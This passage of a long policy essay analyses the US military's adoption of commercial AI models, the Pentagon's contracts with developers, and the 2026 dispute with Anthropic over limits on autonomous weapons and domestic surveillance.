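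The military version of ChatGPT has much the same basic functions as the commercial one. Users can chat with it, upload files, organise work into projects and build custom versions for recurring jobs such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon intends it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Some users find the portal well behind what they can buy for themselves. One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents. The last complaint may not apply everywhere, because a Navy photograph from July shows the portal's task force training sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The 20-minute figure is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares two whole set-ups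 rather than two models. Still, most of the missing functions are connections to other software, which a more capable model would not supply.

### What the 2025 agreements required

The July 2025 agreements set out the developers' own obligations. They are "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that let the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside most of its ordinary purchasing rules. The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

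HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* values Anthropic's agreement at up to $1,999,998, about a hundredth of the $200 million ceiling. The smaller figure is probably what the Pentagon committed at the start.

The companies also agreed to do more than deliver software. Each agreement has an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the Pentagon exchange information with each other. The companies were to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers of coming models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies data and military conflict, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts' stated purposes are broader and vaguer, and the redactions make it hard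 to know how much of the work fits her description.

Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the forecasting provision. She told Biddle that a company reporting on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is sound but incomplete. Developers know about their unreleased models before anyone else does, and an independent assessor would need their cooperation. The Pentagon therefore has a good reason to ask the companies, though not to rely on their answers alone.

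The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a later amendment to OpenAI's agreement required the company to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with the company contained the phrase.

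There are reasons to doubt these denials. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after the reporters contacted OpenAI. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an amendment with the same number. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has produced the final text, which would settle the question. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents came from the government.

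Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. Khlaaf thinks the phrase likely means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something closer to the fix at the disease control agency, which was meant to stop the model from refusing legitimate work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for air strikes when The Intercept asked, so a model for military targeting would need to refuse less, though how much less is unknown.

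The documents do not describe the "national security problem sets" that OpenAI was to refine its models for. OpenAI's 27 February 2026 contract for classified networks has a section with that heading, but the government redacted the section's entire text. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

### Use in operations

The first reported use of Claude in a major operation was in January 2026, when US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Brennan Center says the military "reportedly" used Claude, while Axios states it as fact. Axios also reports the Pentagon's claim that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denies.

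In a declaration in the court case, Michael said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. The District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation, but noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael's statement amounts to official confirmation that the military used Claude in an operation. Press reports, not the court, link the operation to Venezuela, and what Claude did there remains unclear.

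Some of the evidence about the Iran campaign is again anonymous. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* cites two unnamed people familiar with the technology, who said that US forces were using it as the war widened. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states without qualification that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven. Michael's remarks about moving Maven to other models confirm on the record that Claude had been part of the platform, but they don't confirm reports that it helped produce hundreds of target recommendations.

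The Pentagon has continued to work on faster targeting tools. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* on software agents for this purpose and on persistent concerns about who controls them. Providing options within seconds was the tool's aim, and is not evidence of how it performs in combat.

In an interview for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the chief digital and AI officer of Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, openly discussed another use of AI in the Iran war. During the war, technical experts sat with the command's staff and built dozens of prototype applications, some of them AI bots. Much of the command's work, such as fitting cargo to the available aircraft and ships, resembles that of a civilian freight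 company.

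## The case that military use follows from release

By 2025 the leading American developers had opened their models to the military, but that doesn't show that anyone should have expected it when they first released them. The argument for expecting it rests on general premises about the technology, the market and the state, and different writers have defended different parts of it. In its strongest form it has four premises:

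1. Generality: the abilities that make a model useful in an office also make it useful to a military staff or an intelligence agency.
2. Substitution: an armed force that wants such a model needs only one capable supplier to agree.
3. Rivalry: each major state fears that another will adopt the technology first, so it will want the model and pay for it.
4. State power: no government leaves a capability that could decide a war under private control.

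If all four are true, then once a developer releases a frontier model, armed forces will want it, somebody will sell it to them, and the government will end up deciding how they may use it.

The four premises support different forms of the claim. Generality, rivalry and substitution all support the weak claim, that some military will use a released model. Substitution also supports the strong claim about a state's purchases as a whole, because a buyer that can always go elsewhere can hold out for its own terms. Only the premise about state power supports the strong claim about a single company's model. None of the four directly supports the middle claim, that the developer will itself become a supplier. Generality comes closest, because armed forces depend on civilian industry for this kind of technology.

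### Generality

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, finds many different uses, and brings most of its benefits only after people redesign other things around it. Screws don't qualify, even though nearly every industry uses them, because they only fasten things. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies this idea to armed forces, with electricity as the test case. In the Franco-Prussian War the French used searchlights to reveal the troops besieging Paris. Navies later fired their guns electrically from one central trigger, armies coordinated by telegraph, and in 1904 Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

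In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) calls AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Image recognition, for example, can tag holiday photographs or search drone footage for Project Maven. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, so his description applies even more strongly to ChatGPT, which can do many.

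The Pentagon's own plans fit the premise. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reproduces the department's list of uses for generative AI. The "warfighting" uses include command and control, operational planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and the "enterprise management" uses include finance, human resources, legal analysis and procurement. Logistics appears under both.

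Ding and Dafoe also give a reason to expect civilian firms to become suppliers. A general-purpose technology has far more uses in the civilian economy than in the armed forces, so most of the money and talent goes there, and a military has to draw on it. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer and inventor, complained in 1896 that most of the Navy's proficient electricians had left for civilian jobs. Russia's army had no strong civilian industry to draw on. It sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but in 1914 it still lacked telephones and the skill to encrypt its messages. The Germans obtained its marching orders and destroyed much of a Russian army at Tannenberg. On this evidence, a state that wants to use frontier AI well will need at least some of the companies that make it, though any particular company may not agree to help.

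The same history shows that a technology's generality is a limited guide to how militaries will use it. Experts and popular writers of the 1880s and 1890s expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons, such as rays that would destroy whole armies, but electricity mostly changed communications. Even Fiske, among the best forecasters of his time, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe conclude that the breadth of a general-purpose technology makes its particular military effects very hard to foresee. Someone who watched the release of ChatGPT could say with confidence that soldiers would use it for something, but could not have predicted from its generality alone that a language model would be working inside a targeting platform a few years later.

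Ding and Dafoe also expected the process to be slow. The British fleet had radio by 1900, twelve years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but the US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its military gestation could last until around the 2050s. The quick take-up of GenAI.mil seems to count against this but doesn't clearly refute it, because Ding and Dafoe were dating the point at which a technology makes armed forces much more effective across many applications, which a count of users doesn't measure. But first use now comes much sooner than it did with radio, probably because a soldier can open a finished product in a web browser.

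Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy from 2022 to 2024. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, he called the use of AI in conventional intelligence and surveillance "inevitable" and said the open question was where, how and for what. He added that a ChatGPT or a Claude trained on data from the internet would not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch faster, because that requires its own data. He had already conceded in a 2018 article that the most important military uses of AI might have no civilian counterpart. The generality premise is therefore strong for staff work, which resembles civilian office work, but much weaker for sensors and weapons.

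### Substitution

In *Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery essay written as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Ben Thompson expected the department to remove the company's models and assumed that "an alternative will take their place". A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable even in an industry that mostly dislikes military work.

Suppose that each of n capable suppliers refuses with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.8^n, so the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 36 per cent for two suppliers, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the result depends on it. If each of ten suppliers refused with a probability of 0.95, the chance of at least one acceptance would fall to 40 per cent.

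The calculation also assumes that the companies decide independently, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one company's refusal makes another's no more or less likely. A joint pledge that held would break this condition. If ten companies always made the same decision, and refused 80 per cent of the time, the buyer's chance of finding a seller would be 20 per cent, the same as with a single supplier. A law against such sales would also break the condition, by pushing every supplier's probability of refusal towards 1 at the same time.

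Dependence between the companies' decisions can also help the buyer. Each company that refuses leaves a more valuable contract for the rest, which may make another more willing to accept. In the extreme case, no two companies accept together, and the buyer's chance of finding a supplier is the sum of the separate chances, up to 100 per cent. The buyer's chance can therefore vary widely even though every supplier in the table refuses 80 per cent of the time.

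| Capable suppliers | All decide alike | Each decides independently | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 100% |

How companies influence one another therefore matters as much as how many there are. From 2024, American developers probably encouraged one another to accept military work. Earlier, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all still had bans or pledges, they may have encouraged one another to refuse it. But a pledge is fragile because the company that breaks it can win the whole contract. A law with penalties is harder to break, but the state that would have to pass it also buys the technology.

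The number of capable suppliers depends on what the military wants. Several firms could label objects in drone footage when Google left Project Maven, but only a few can build a frontier model. Even so, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks by May 2026. The military could also use a published open-weight model, if it is good enough for the job, and the developer couldn't withhold it.

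If ten suppliers decide independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the buyer has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. Each supplier still has an 80 per cent chance of staying out, and on average eight of them do. Substitution can therefore make military use of frontier models nearly certain without making any given developer likely to take part. The prospect of substitution may still influence executives, since a company that expects a rival to accept has less reason to think its own refusal will achieve anything.

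### Rivalry

A government usually can't see how far a rival has got with a new military technology. If only the rival adopts it, the government may lose a war. If both adopt it, neither gains much but neither falls behind. Adoption therefore looks safer whatever the rival does, even if the government's fear of the rival's progress is mistaken.

China and the United States have both talked in these terms for years. Horowitz notes that China's 2017 national AI strategy set out to build a first-mover advantage. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) reports that a US congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025, the US Energy Secretary called the race "Manhattan Project 2".

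The incentive extends well beyond two countries. Horowitz argues that nearly every kind of government has a reason to want military AI. Democracies want to put fewer soldiers at risk, autocracies want to rely less on soldiers they don't trust, and rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, want machines to make up for a shortage of recruits. With so many possible adopters, the weak claim is very hard to refute.

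Public release probably intensifies the rivalry. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of such a capability. When a developer puts a new model on the internet, every military can immediately learn what it can do and assume that the others have noticed. Rivals have much less to react to when a programme is secret.

But a military that fears falling behind may still fail to adopt a new technology. Horowitz reads decades of research as showing that a technology's effect depends much more on how governments and organisations choose to use it than on the technology itself. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, because it favoured its battleships, treated the carrier mainly as a base for spotter planes. Japan and the United States made it a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare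 and failed. Rivalry is better evidence that armed forces will buy frontier models than that they will use them well or make them central to their operations.

States in a rivalry also hold back from some uses, and rivals have at times agreed to limit a weapon they both wanted. Horowitz says in the Texas National Security Review interview that the United States does not want AI in the innermost parts of nuclear command and control. A country confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike does not need to act quickly, because it could still retaliate. He worries more about countries without that confidence, such as North Korea, which might hand decisions to machines because they fear losing their leaders in the first minutes of a war. Rivalry therefore predicts different uses by different states.

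### State power

Thompson's essay gives the best-known argument for the fourth premise. He starts from the view that international law has effect only where somebody has the force to impose it. He then cites Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI really is that important, Thompson reasons, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson grants that current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military, but his argument is about how powerful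 Amodei says they will become.

The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, reaches the same conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state that loses its monopoly on force can no longer make laws or keep order, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. He sees only two options, submitting to the state or trying to overthrow it. Developers helped make this case themselves. According to the Takshashila Institution, they compared AI to nuclear weapons to justify leaving it with a few responsible companies, and did not foresee that a government might accept the comparison but refuse to leave AI with those companies.

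Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He meant, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expected officials to take the matter seriously only after alarming demonstrations, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required nationalisation, since the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Like Thompson, he was forecasting what the state would do, though he also thought a government project was the least bad choice.

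*The End of the Foundation Model Era* makes the broadest claim, arguing from history. It lists nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and concludes that governments have taken authority over the national security applications of every technology of this sort. It adds that the government wants several AI vendors because it would have no leverage with only one.

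Wiblin has two replies to Thompson. One is that Thompson slides from predicting the state's behaviour to accepting it. This is partly fair, because Thompson does write that might makes right and that Anthropic needs to align itself with that reality. But he also gives a separate reason: the public can vote out a President but can't vote out Amodei. That reason has to be judged as an argument about democracy. In any case, the slide doesn't weaken Thompson's forecast of what the state will do.

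The other reply does bear on the forecast. Wiblin argues that if the government really saw AI companies as builders of private nuclear weapons, it would have dealt with the whole industry. It would have worried about careless developers and about designs leaking to China, proposed legislation, and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, in March 2026 he saw it punishing one company, Anthropic, over contract terms while offering looser terms to its rivals. He adds that it had accepted the same conditions from OpenAI for ending a contract that it called intolerable from Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, which traces the whole conflict to the vendor's freedom to withdraw its service.

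Smith unintentionally strengthens Wiblin's point when he complains that the general public has access to AI agents with no licensing or monitoring. A government that believed AI was a superweapon would hardly have let the public buy it. Defenders of the premise can answer that governments react late. Aschenbrenner expects this, and recalls that after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research and waited months for it. The answer is plausible, but if both action and inaction fit the premise, the government's conduct so far is little evidence for it.

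Another, simpler explanation of the Pentagon's demand is that large customers dislike conditions on what they buy, and one as large as the Pentagon can often refuse them. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to such limits, and that its rational response would have been to cancel the contract. Ordinary bargaining power can explain why a state would want an "any lawful use" clause, which supports the modest version of the strong claim without assuming that AI is as decisive as the atomic bomb. But bargaining power doesn't explain why the Pentagon went further and tried to exclude the company.

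Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and the record so far is mixed. The agreements of May 2026 look something like the arrangement with Boeing that he describes. But the companies haven't merged, and as late as 30 October Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still calling for the government to take them over. The forecast is also loose enough to be hard to prove wrong, since contracts alone might count as "some form" of project. More importantly for the question of release, his project doesn't need a released model. The state would step in because of what a model could do, even if the developer had never let anyone outside use it. Release would matter only by showing officials what the model could do.

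The historical argument is also imprecise about what authority over a technology "in national security applications" means. Hardly anyone would deny that a government controls what its own forces and contractors do, but cryptography is a counterexample to the broader claim that it controls the technology in private hands. The US government classed encryption as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but open-source software spread beyond its reach. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* concedes that the government lost and maintains that it had at least established the principle of access, but a principle the government could not enforce is weak support for the claim that it sets the terms.

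Adam Thierer, who opposes state control of AI, reads the same history differently. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, especially in information and communications. If these calls always come but only sometimes lead to control, they are weak evidence of what will happen with AI.

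### Whether the nuclear comparison supports the claim

Thompson, Smith and Aschenbrenner all rely on the example of nuclear weapons, the clearest case of a decisive capability that states kept for themselves. But the United States did this largely by statute. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of fissile material and control of the plants that made it, and in 1954 it let private companies run reactors under licence. Companies still help make parts of nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner points out, but they may never possess a finished one. Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier models, so the Pentagon had to use contracts and procurement powers to seek the kind of control that the law gave nuclear authorities.

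Nuclear technology also developed in the opposite order. The US government built the bomb in secret and allowed civilian nuclear power afterwards, so no private owner ever had a bomb to give up. The case shows that a state can keep a decisive weapon out of private hands if it acts at the start, but Thompson describes a situation in which companies already own the technology and have sold it to the public. His company with private nuclear weapons is a thought experiment, even if its ending is plausible. The bomb also can't be an example of military use following from release, because nobody released it.

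It also fits badly with the generality premise. Ding and Dafoe contrast general-purpose technologies with nuclear fission, which had only a few military applications and where an arsenal doesn't depend on a strong civilian industry. The case for expecting military use relies on a likeness to electricity to explain why armed forces will want AI, and on a likeness to the bomb to explain why the state will take control of it. AI could have features of both, but the more widely a technology spreads through offices, factories and foreign countries, the harder it is for a government to control.

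Wartime control of electricity is a closer precedent for state power over AI than the Manhattan Project. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that war factories could have it. The government claimed priority in an emergency but left the companies in business. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, against Anthropic resembles that arrangement. A state following that precedent would override a developer's terms when it judged the need great enough, but would leave most of the technology in private hands.

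## The case for supplying the military, with and without the developer's limits

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Pentagon officials who broke with his company agree that developers should supply the armed forces of democracies. They disagree about whether developers may set their own limits on military use or must leave those limits to the state.

### Why both camps want democracies to have the technology

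Amodei argues that democracies must match and outclass autocracies militarily, and he gives this as Anthropic's reason for supplying defence and intelligence agencies. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* discussed the possibility that authoritarian governments would use AI to repress their citizens in ways that nobody could easily reverse. *The Adolescence of Technology* explains that a dictator today needs people to carry out his orders, and people often balk at the most inhumane ones, but machines would not. Amodei also doesn't see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military alone controlled what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because each generation of AI can help design the next, a small lead might grow until no rival could close it. China worries him most because it combines the second-strongest AI industry with an autocratic government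 and a high-tech surveillance state.

Amodei is not confident that the threat of nuclear retaliation makes this unnecessary. Powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a country being taken over through surveillance and propaganda might never have a clear moment to respond with nuclear weapons. He admits that none of this may be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. The argument supports keeping ahead of China more directly than any particular use of the models the Pentagon has now.

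OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2024, when it called for democracies to stay in the lead in AI. Amodei calls the alliance he wants the "entente". Tegmark, a physicist, considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical views. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies and would arm a government that had itself just invaded a sovereign country. This objection challenges the assumption, which Amodei's argument depends on, that an elected government will use AI as a democracy should. Amodei partly concedes the point by ranking democracies with strong AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party on his list of actors to worry about. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

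In *The Technological Republic*, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that the software industry has an obligation to return to the work of national defence. Palantir posted similar theses on X, which YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) reproduces. Palantir wrote that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and that its engineers must help defend that country. It also argued that adversaries will build AI weapons without pausing for debate. It added that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, "and the same goes for software", even while citizens argue about whether the war is right.

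Karp has a commercial stake in this. Fortune (2026) called the break with Anthropic a direct operational threat to Palantir, whose platform depends on using models such as Claude in defence work. His argument also doesn't settle whether developers may set limits. An engineer who owes a debt to the country does not obviously owe it to whichever officials run the defence department, and could accept the debt but still refuse to help spy on fellow citizens.

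Pentagon officials add that AI can prevent mistakes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave Pirate Wires (2026) the example of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly in space. In the about 90 seconds available to respond, AI might tell a warhead from a decoy and choose the right weapon. In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said a human operator might not be able to make out the target at all. This argument requires only that the AI make fewer mistakes than a person would in the same conditions. That is plausible when the person has no time to think, but less so when a trained soldier can stop and look again.

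### Amodei's case for the supplier's limits

In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei defended two exclusions for different reasons. He ruled out fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks frontier AI is not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, though he wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

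A developer has probably seen more of its model's failures than any customer. But Anthropic knows much less about the military setting, since it can't read the Pentagon's prompts and doesn't run the Pentagon's evaluations. Anthropic's expertise is a good reason for it to warn the Pentagon and refuse to vouch for the model, but a weaker reason for it to make the final decision, especially if the Pentagon's tests of a complete weapon contradicted Anthropic's general impression of the model.

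*The Adolescence of Technology* contains a different objection to the same weapons. Amodei fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", because a few people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Better engineering would not remove this danger and might increase it, since a more reliable drone army is more useful to someone seizing power. The worry in his essay should therefore grow as models improve, even though the exclusion in his statement should lapse. His remedy in the essay is closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, which no supplier can provide through a contract.

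He excluded mass domestic surveillance because he thinks lawmakers did not foresee it when they wrote existing law. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and assembling them used to take more labour than any agency could spare. AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of every person's life. In the essay he adds that recording every conversation in public places would probably be constitutional. This was impractical because nobody could sort through the recordings, but a model could transcribe them and infer the loyalties of most citizens. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

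The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails against the unethical use*. But Amodei's point is that much of what he fears is legal. Michael complained more directly that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system", and he told Pirate Wires that AI companies scrape the internet on a massive scale themselves. He has a point about consistency, although a company can't arrest anyone based on what it collects. His complaint also suggests that the two sides disagreed about a real practice, even though he insisted that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business.

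OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" wording and relies on existing statutes to rule out the worst cases. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which criticizes the agreement, reports that readers who studied national security law reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic. Citing the statutes in a contract does not fill any gaps in them.

But a gap in the law is first of all a reason to change the law. Amodei agrees, and would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He defends the contract terms as a stopgap, arguing that "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line". An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) praises Anthropic's stand but questions why citizens should trust a company that could change its mind tomorrow. Anthropic had loosened its terms for government customers more than once since 2024, which supports that doubt. A harsher criticism, published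 in Small Wars Journal, is that Anthropic's virtue is selective because the company sells at full speed a technology it expects to put many people out of work. That criticism has no bearing on whether the government should track citizens with AI, though it may lower one's opinion of Anthropic.

Supporters of early engagement also argue that a supplier gains a say in how the military uses its product. Anthropic had such a say for a time, when its Pentagon contracts included its two exclusions. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, these had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. But The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* argues that Anthropic faced threats of compulsion only because it had offered its models for defence work, so other developers might conclude that they should never begin. Anthropic's influence also depended on Claude being the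 only model on the classified systems. This gave the Pentagon a strong reason to tolerate Anthropic's terms, but that reason weakened as soon as rivals agreed to supply their own models.

### The case for leaving the limits to the state

Michael accepts limits that suit military work. "We want guardrails," he told reporters before the Pentagon issued its ultimatum. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, he objected to a company dictating policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He argued that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own rules is making policy without being elected. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" in a January speech quoted by PBS. In a post on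 X on 27 February, reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, makes the broadest form of the democratic objection. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that these decisions must stay "in the hands of the people", through the leaders they elect. He says that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy.

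This objection is strongest when the military has only one capable supplier, as it briefly did with Claude. If the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, a company that refuses a use withholds only its own product. Amodei accepted that the department was entitled to choose other contractors. Luckey also says he will sell to whomever the government tells him he can, but a law that forbids sales to an enemy does not oblige a company to sell to its own government on any terms.

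Elected leaders were divided too. Whitesides (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Hegseth that the reported ultimatum risked sidestepping congressional oversight. Michael argues as if Congress has chosen to allow everything it has not forbidden, but Congress may not have decided yet about surveillance with AI.

Luckey's objection to vague terms is harder to answer. Even a seemingly reasonable clause, such as a ban on targeting civilians, requires somebody to decide whether a man who drives ammunition to the front counts as a civilian, and how much danger to his neighbours is acceptable. Commanders and their lawyers make those decisions under the laws of war and answer for them. A vendor that enforced its own definition would be making them too, without access to the intelligence or responsibility for the outcome. Having several vendors would add to the problem. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon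 could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey describes planners having to check an operation against five companies' different limits.

Anthropic's exclusions contain vague words too. It is unclear whether an agency that buys the location records of 10,000 people living near a base is conducting "mass" surveillance. But "lawful" also needs interpretation, and under an "any lawful use" clause the government's own lawyers interpret it first. Neither side can write a contract that removes the need for judgement, and they disagree about whose judgement should be used.

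Michael's practical objection is that a commander can't depend on a supplier's consent. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of things he couldn't do with Claude, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. Over the next three months of negotiation, he put scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night and only an automated laser can stop them. He says Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away. Anthropic agreed again, by his account, but wanted the Pentagon to call each time it needed an exception, a claim the company has called "patently false". Michael decided that he couldn't predict every use for a department of three million people, or for the next twenty years, so he asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses instead.

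Even if Anthropic never asked for such calls, Michael's account identifies a real problem with broad bans that have exceptions, because the buyer must foresee each exception, which is hard in war. The problem was much smaller by the time the two sides broke. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that the company supported every lawful national security use except the two it had named. Both of Michael's scenarios involve shooting down machines at great speed. Militaries have long used purpose-built systems for that, so the scenarios are of little help in deciding whether a language model should choose human targets.

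Michael also feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation. The company denies ever implying this, and it had no technical means to withdraw the model. But a supplier's consent can matter even when it cannot shut a model off, because an officer who knows that a use would breach the contract may hesitate, and a supplier that disapproves can withhold its next model.

Luckey himself weakened the objection in principle to suppliers' limits when he told Axios that somebody "probably could have gotten something equivalent" to Anthropic's policies by negotiating more tactfully. OpenAI says its own contract has the same safeguards. If the Pentagon would have accepted equivalent limits from a more agreeable company, it can't regard every supplier's limit as an attack on democracy.

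### Whether ordinary defence contracts contain such limits

Dean Ball defends Anthropic in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, writing that defence contracts "routinely contain operational use restrictions". For example, a telecommunications company may forbid the use of its system in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, so that flying it in others breaches the warranty. Ball describes these terms in general and quotes no contract. He does have some authority on the Trump administration's policy. According to EconTalk (2026), he was the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan and was working for it when it expanded Anthropic's deal, though not on the deal itself. Neither he nor the Pentagon disputes that the Biden and Trump administrations both accepted Anthropic's exclusions before the Trump administration changed its mind.

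Ball then concedes that the military probably shouldn't agree to terms that set policy, and that companies probably shouldn't ask for them. A manufacturer that has not certified a jet above a certain altitude is reporting a technical limit, while one that says "you may not fly this jet above such-and-such an altitude" is making policy. He would rather have a law, but he doubts that Congress can still pass one in time. He also admits that the boundary between technical limits and policy is hard to draw. One of his examples, a ban on using a communications system in a particular country, could reflect a licence, a technical fault or the owner's opinion of a war.

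Ball distinguishes limits on what a product can safely do from limits set by policy, and Anthropic's two exclusions are one of each. As Amodei's statement defends it, the limit on autonomous weapons concerns what Claude can safely do, and would end when Claude improved. The limit on surveillance is policy, since the objection would grow stronger as Claude got better at assembling Americans' data. The argument from defence contracts therefore supports Anthropic well on weapons and poorly on surveillance, although its argument about gaps in the law is strongest on surveillance.

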